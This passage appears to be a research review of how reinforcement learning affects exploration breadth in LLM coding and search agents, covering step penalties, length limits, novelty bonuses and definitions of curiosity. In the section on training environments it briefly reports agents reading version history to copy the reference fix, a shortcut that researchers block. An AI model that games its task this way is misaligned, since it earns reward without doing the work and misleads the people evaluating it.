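where rᵢ is the run's reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes the model more likely to repeat every action in a run with a positive advantage, and less likely to repeat the actions in a run with a negative one.

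Suppose four of eight runs fix the export bug. Each successful run has an advantage of +1 and each failed run −1. Training then reinforces a pointless re-read in a successful run and discourages a useful read of the configuration in a failed one. Over many runs, pointless reads occur about equally often in successes and failures, so their effects roughly cancel. Useful reads occur more often in successes, so they become more common.

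The strength of this effect depends on how often the agent already does the reading. If it opens a file in a share p of its runs, and succeeds at rate q₁ when it does and q₀ when it doesn't, the push towards opening the file is proportional to

p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₀)

in the simplest version of the method, which doesn't divide by σ. An equally useful read gets about 25 times less reinforcement if the agent makes it in 1% of runs than if it makes it in half of them. If the agent never makes it, training has nothing to reinforce.

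The model also learns nothing from a task when every run gets the same score. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, trained a coding agent with eight runs per task. In one scaffold, the share of tasks on which all eight runs scored the same rose from 44.7% to 51.4% during training, mainly because the model solved more tasks in every run. Wide and narrow reading earn the same reward on those tasks, so training doesn't favour either one.

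Some methods assign credit to each action separately. *A^2Agent* (2026) compares each tool call with alternatives made after the same exploration history. It reports that this helps a small model learn targeted search instead of redundant broad search, so more precise credit can make exploration narrower.

### When reading pays

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a configuration file matters in 1 of every 20 training tasks. In that task, reading the file raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.9, and in the other 19 it makes no difference. Looking at the file in every task therefore raises average success by

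(0.9 − 0.2) / 20 = 0.035.

Now suppose that each step costs 0.01 of the reward.

| What the agent does | Average gain | Average cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the file in every task, in one step | 0.035 | 0.010 | +0.025 |
| Searches for the file in every task, in four steps | 0.035 | 0.040 | −0.005 |
| Searches in four steps, but only when the file matters | 0.035 | 0.002 | +0.033 |

With a penalty for each step, a single read increases an agent's net reward, but a routine four-step search does not. Agents get the most reward by searching only when they see a cue, such as an error message that mentions a setting. The penalty therefore favours agents that search in response to cues over agents that search out of habit. An agent that relies on cues may do well in training and still miss a problem that comes without one.

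Whether routine search is worthwhile also depends on the mix of tasks. If the file mattered in 1 task of 15, the average gain would be 0.047, enough to justify the search. With no penalty per step, the search would be worthwhile even at 1 in 20, although training might be slow to pick up a gain that small because results vary randomly between runs.

### What penalties and limits do

Penalties in real training runs are often about this small. Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to name the files that a fix would change. The reward was file F1, which combines the precision and recall of the submitted files. In one version, the researchers multiplied this reward by

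1 − min(0.08, 0.01 × max(0, T − 2)),

where T is the number of turns. Each turn after the second costs 1% of the reward, up to a maximum of 8%. A run that finds none of the right files loses nothing, because its reward is already zero.

Before reinforcement learning, the model took about 8.5 turns per issue. After training with the penalty, it took 3.7 turns and made about two searches. Its file F1 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 Python issues, was 67.3 with or without the penalty. On a set covering seven other languages, it was 53.4 with the penalty and 54.0 without. Most of the extra turns evidently did little to raise the score. But the score counts only files that the developers' fix changed, so finding useful context in other files did not raise it.

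*Harness-1* (2026) uses a gentler penalty for a search agent. The penalty starts at 20 turns and never exceeds 0.02, less than the 0.035 gain in the example above. The reward also includes a term for recall over the whole trajectory, with a weight of 0.3, so the agent seems to earn reward directly for coming across relevant documents.

Larger penalties on searching can lower accuracy. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025), a penalty on the number of searches gave the highest accuracy and a steady number of turns at a weight of 0.1, but accuracy fell at a weight of 0.3. With no penalty, the number of turns was erratic and sometimes excessive. *SAAS* (2026) also reports that rewarding only the final answer led to excessive searching, but that a fixed penalty suppressed necessary searches and training collapsed at around step 250. Part of the difficulty is that the model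 learned to answer more questions from memory as it trained, so the number of searches it needed kept changing.

A penalty on repeated searches seems safer. *DeepDive* (2025) penalised redundant searches, which cut tool calls by about 14% and raised accuracy late in training. If most of the eliminated calls were repeats, the agent searched less without exploring less broadly.

Limits on length can have similar effects without any explicit penalty. *LexiHorizon* (2026) compares two versions of a 9-billion-parameter search agent. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, many runs reached the limit, and tool use then fell sharply. With 128,000 tokens, tool use gradually rose and levelled off. The lower limit caused the fall, but a researcher who saw only the 64,000-token version could easily conclude that reinforcement learning discourages searching.

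A step limit doesn't always make agents shorten their runs. In *CodeScout* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model often used up its steps without submitting an answer, and its reward fell to nearly zero. The fix was a bonus for ending the run, but under the published formula, the agent gets it only if it finishes on exactly the last permitted step. If the formula is accurate, the bonus also encourages the agent to use every step.

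Tool use can also decline while results improve. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with ReTool, an existing method. Accuracy on the training tasks rose, but the model increasingly answered without using tools. A modified method kept tool use high and did better on new tasks. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports a milder decline in a medical search agent that had already undergone supervised training. On the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp, the average number of tool calls used to reach a correct answer fell from 28.1 to 24.0 on one and from 40.0 to 37.1 on the other, while accuracy rose slightly on both.

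### Coding agents that read more

Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, on 2,699 coding tasks in three scaffolds, with a reward of 1 if the tests passed and 0 otherwise. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 with the same kind of reward on 5,545 tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a feature that the researchers had removed from an open-source project. The table shows averages from early and late in training; the figures for Du and colleagues come from the OpenHands scaffold.

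| Study | Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Distinct files examined before the first edit | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| | Turns per run | 46.6 | 83.1 |
| *CodeMidas*, training tasks | Read and search calls before the first edit | 27.2 | 40.1 |
| *CodeMidas*, SWE-bench Pro | Read and search calls before the first edit | 23.1 | 35.5 |
| | Turns per run | 37.3 | 50.1 |
| *CodeMidas*, ProgramBench | Read and search calls before the first edit | 55.7 | 83.6 |
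| | Turns per run | 155.1 | 122.8 |
| *CodeMidas*, Terminal-Bench | Read and search calls before the first edit | 11.9 | 16.8 |
| | Turns per run | 59.2 | 69.5 |

These studies are the best available evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reading, because each followed one model through training. The model in *CodeMidas* read more on three benchmarks that were not part of its training data, and it also got better at all three. On ProgramBench, where agents build whole programs, the share of programs that passed at least 95% of their tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%.

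Both training set-ups gave the agents good reasons to read. Neither study mentions a penalty for extra steps, and both set generous limits. *CodeMidas* allowed up to 500 turns, and Du and colleagues allowed 200,000 tokens of context. *CodeMidas* also favoured tasks that require reasoning across a codebase, and about two-thirds of its reference solutions change at least two files. Du and colleagues kept only tasks that another model had solved in one to three of four attempts, which excluded the easiest ones.

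It's less clear whether the extra reading caused the improvement. *CodeMidas* compared runs on the same task at the same stage of training. Runs with above-median exploration succeeded 0.7 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 3.7), so the true effect could be zero or as large as the 3.5-point gain in the illustrative example. Reading may also have increased as a side effect of something else that training rewarded, such as planning more before writing code.

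In Du and colleagues' study, the share of SWE-bench Verified test runs in which the agent edited the wrong file fell from 6.4% to 3.0%, as one would expect if wider reading helped it find the right place. Over the same period, the share in which it used up its budget repeating itself rose from 1.6% to 5.4%.

### Longer runs and broader runs

An agent can open more files because it spends a larger share of its calls looking at them or because it works longer. Du and colleagues' figures suggest that longer runs explain most of the increase. The agent's runs had 78% more turns, while the share of its calls spent looking at files hardly changed, from 34.6% to 34.3%. Viewing files with the dedicated tool rose from 14.5% to 24.6% of all calls, but inspecting them through the shell fell from 20.1% to 9.7%.

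In the longer runs, the agent explored more broadly before its first edit, reading twice as many distinct files. The share of runs in which it re-read a file after changing it also rose, from 73.6% to 98.1%. A count of all reads would not have separated these two changes.

The scaffold affected how much the runs grew. With the same starting model and tasks, the model's average output rose from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens in OpenHands, but only from 41,000 to 51,000 in Claude Code. Du and colleagues give the number of files only for OpenHands, so that number may have risen much less in other scaffolds.

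Longer runs and more exploration don't always go together. On ProgramBench, MiMo-V2.5 made 50% more read and search calls before its first edit, but its runs had 21% fewer turns. The call count includes repeated reads of the same file, so some of the increase could be re-reading.

Evidence from other studies is mostly about the length of runs. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes more exploratory activity as the main effect of reinforcement learning on its coding agent, but it counts more thinking, messages and tool calls as exploratory activity. Tool errors also rose from 5.9 to 8.8 per run, and training eventually collapsed as runs became too long. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter agent took noticeably more turns as it trained, while 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions found their targets with fewer, more precise calls. Neither result shows how many different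 files the agents saw.

The number of unique searches, which excludes exact repeats, is a more useful measure for search agents. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) tracks this alongside document recall. Its agents assess what they have found so far. Rewarding assessments that led to better searching more than doubled the number of unique searches and raised recall, compared with self-assessment without such a reward. When the reward had too little weight, the agent drifted back to shallow searching.

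### Free exploration after training on tasks

*Look Before You Leap* (May 2026) provides the strongest evidence that training on tasks can narrow exploration. Ye and colleagues put agents in three text-based environments: ALFWorld, a simulated household; ScienceWorld, where agents carry out experiments; and TextCraft, where they gather materials and discover recipes. The researchers gave the agents no task, but prompted them to explore systematically and understand the environment. The agents could take up to 100 steps or stop earlier.

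The researchers measured checkpoint coverage, the share of preset checkpoints that an agent reaches. A program extracted the checkpoints from each game's internal data. They were places to visit, objects to find and actions that work, such as opening a particular drawer. The program scored agents without a language model judge. It credited a place when the agent received its description, an object when it appeared after the agent interacted with or examined something, and an action when the agent performed it successfully.

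After exploring, each agent summarised what it had learned. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then attempted tasks in the same environments with that summary in its prompt. Because the same model always did the tasks, any difference in success came from the summaries. The last column shows how each summary changed Qwen3-4B's success rate, in percentage points, compared with no summary.

| Exploring model | Average steps | ALFWorld coverage | ScienceWorld coverage | TextCraft coverage | Effect on Qwen3-4B |
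|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 19.3% | 32.1% | 15.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 9 | 11.2% | 15.4% | 11.3% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43 | 35.5% | 29.3% | 20.6% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 31 | 32.8% | 12.9% | 10.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 36.8% | 33.7% | 22.1% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 52.3% | 38.7% | 57.6% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 96.8% | 89.3% | 82.5% | +8.6 |

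Reinforcement learning that rewarded only task completion lowered both models' coverage in every environment. Average coverage fell from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B.

Much of the fall in Qwen2.5-7B's coverage probably came from stopping early. Its average number of steps fell by about 80%, but its coverage fell by only 43%. In one example, a task-trained model looked at the room once, wrote "done" and covered nothing. It then described a generic household and wrote that it needed to explore. Qwen3-4B also covered slightly less of ALFWorld after training, but stopping early can't explain this because it took more steps, 35.5 compared with 19.2 before.

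These results don't show that the trained models explore less when they have a task. Training had rewarded them only for reaching goals, so they may have lost the ability to follow instructions that don't set a goal. They had presumably also been trained in the same kinds of environment, and a model that has already learned how drawers work has less need to try them. But this learning didn't always transfer to changed environments. When Ye and colleagues moved objects, changed what some actions required or added distracting objects in ALFWorld, a task-trained model's success rate fell substantially.

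The summaries helped only when they came from the two models with the highest coverage. Among the other models, coverage didn't predict the summaries' effect. For example, Qwen3-4B covered less after training, yet its summaries did less harm. A short or inaccurate summary may be worse than none, and the differences between the smaller models may be noise.

Ye and colleagues then rewarded exploration directly. For every five ordinary task runs, they added one exploration run in which the reward was checkpoint coverage. Here each trained model explored for itself before doing the tasks. The table shows average success over the three environments.

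| Model | Training reward | Tasks done directly | Tasks done after exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| | exploration only | 39.0% | 43.1% |
| | both | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| | exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| | both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Models trained on both tasks and exploration did better than models trained only on tasks, even without a separate exploration phase. In failed runs, they repeated actions less often (24.9% against 63.4%) and looked for information more often (7.5% against 1.0%). Exploration training alone also raised success rates well above the untrained models' 23% to 25%.

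More exploration training wasn't always better. For Qwen3-4B in ALFWorld, five task runs per exploration run gave the best results. With five exploration runs per task run, success fell from 90.5% to 79.5%. In another test, Ye and colleagues gave summaries from trained explorers to the untrained Qwen3-4B. Summaries based on ten steps of exploration lowered its success, whichever way the explorer had been trained. With more steps, summaries from the explorer trained on both rewards helped more than those from the explorer trained only on tasks.

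Small models can learn to explore when exploration earns a reward, but this method requires a complete list of what there is to find. A game's internal data can provide that list, but a code repository has no equivalent list of facts worth knowing. Rewarding every file opened would be a poor substitute, since most files in a large repository are irrelevant to any one task.

### Training environments without surprises

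Engländer and colleagues suspect that training also teaches models to ignore information they weren't looking for. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate successful runs, in which the output of each command usually fits the plan. The model therefore sees few examples of an agent noticing something unexpected and changing course. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning then strengthens the habit of ignoring unexpected information.

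Their experiments, including the one in which narrow training lowered interaction with planted answers, used only supervised fine-tuning, so the claim about reinforcement learning is untested. It may also be wrong, because in reinforcement learning a model acts on its own plans, which often fail, so it should meet plenty of contradictory evidence and earn more reward when it responds well. In Du and colleagues' study, however, this effect was small. Among runs in which a command failed, the share that went on to solve the task rose only from 63.9% to 66.8%.

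The way researchers prepare training environments gives the hypothesis some indirect support. Du and colleagues hid the version history during training because they found that agents read it to find the fix in 4.6% to 20.5% of runs. *CodeMidas* removes leftover files that could reveal the missing code and rejects tasks where an agent can still recover it. These precautions keep training from rewarding copied answers, but they also mean that an agent rarely benefits from investigating an unexpected file. Hiding the history also prevents an agent from learning to use it legitimately.

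One way to test Engländer and colleagues' claim would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks but in different environments. Unexpected but legitimate clues, such as a note in a log about a changed setting, would sometimes help the first copy but never the second. If the claim is right, the first copy should later follow up more of the unexpected information it sees, including kinds that were absent from its training.

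### Rewarding novelty, and what counts as curiosity

Researchers were rewarding exploration in reinforcement learning long before language-model agents existed. A common method adds a bonus that shrinks with familiarity:

reward = task reward + β / √N(x),

where N(x) is the number of times the agent has visited situation x, and β sets the size of the bonus. If x is a file, the first opening earns β and the fourth earns β/2. With β = 0.01, opening 100 different files would earn as much as solving a task worth 1, so an agent could do well by opening files indiscriminately.

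Another method rewards the agent for reaching observations it predicts poorly. The agent predicts what it will observe next and receives a bonus proportional to the squared error of the prediction, ‖x̂ − x‖². This can cause the agent to keep observing anything random, which researchers call the noisy TV problem. For a coding agent, a log full of random identifiers could have this effect. A later refinement instead rewards learning progress, the fall in prediction error over time. Random identifiers never become more predictable, so the agent soon stops receiving a bonus for reading them.

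Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, draw on this tradition to argue that current language-model agents aren't curious. When an agent reads a file, the text in its prompt changes but the model's weights don't. The agent gathers information, they argue, without improving a model of its environment. They would reserve the word "curious" for a system that meets four conditions:

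1. It predicts how the environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during a run because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them.
4. It keeps what it has learned after the observations have left its context window.

A fifth condition, that the system chooses for itself what to investigate, applies only to open-ended work.

Reinforcement learning does change the weights, but Amayuelas and colleagues argue that it usually does so between runs, while curiosity has to respond to what the agent has just observed. They accept that learning from text in the prompt could meet the first two conditions, but argue that it could not meet the third and fourth on its own.

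The third condition is the hardest to judge. A coding agent that runs a test to decide between two explanations of a bug seems to be acting in order to learn. To pass the paper's proposed test, an agent must prefer informative actions and lose that preference when researchers switch off the signal that rewards learning. An agent with no such separate signal can't pass, however sensibly it investigates. The paper partly allows for this by describing curiosity in such systems as undemonstrated rather than absent.

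The argument is about how agents explore, so it can't be used to predict how many files they open. A model could learn in training to check every log and configuration file and still not be curious by this definition. The distinction matters more in unfamiliar environments, where an agent with a fixed habit of checking certain files might miss something that an agent looking for gaps in its knowledge would find.

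### Isolating the effect of training

A researcher could test how reinforcement learning affects breadth by saving checkpoints of one model before, during and after training, then running them all in one scaffold on tasks from outside the training set. Other conditions would stay fixed, as in the test across generations. *CodeMidas* comes close to this, but its starting model, like Du and colleagues', had probably already been through some reinforcement learning, so the "early" checkpoints don't show how a model explores without it. A model with only supervised training would be a cleaner baseline.

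Checkpoints alone can't show which part of the training caused a change. To find out, the researcher could train four copies of the model, one for each combination of task type (needing one file or several) and step penalty (present or absent). If the incentive analysis is right, breadth should grow most when tasks need several files and steps aren't penalized, and least when one file is enough and steps are penalized. If it grows equally in all four copies, something more general is responsible. The researcher could also train a fifth copy to imitate successful runs on the same tasks, without reinforcement learning, to separate the effect of the reward from that of practice. Each version would need to be trained several times, because a single training run could lead the model to take more or fewer steps by chance.

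At every checkpoint, the researcher would count distinct files and kinds of source, over the whole run and within the first 20 steps. If the counts rose over the whole run but not in the first 20 steps, that would suggest the agent mainly works for longer. Some test tasks should depend on a log or on the version history, even if no training task did. These would show whether the agent has learned to look widely or only in the places that were rewarded in training. Planting information in the environment would show whether the agent also becomes more likely to follow up on what it sees.
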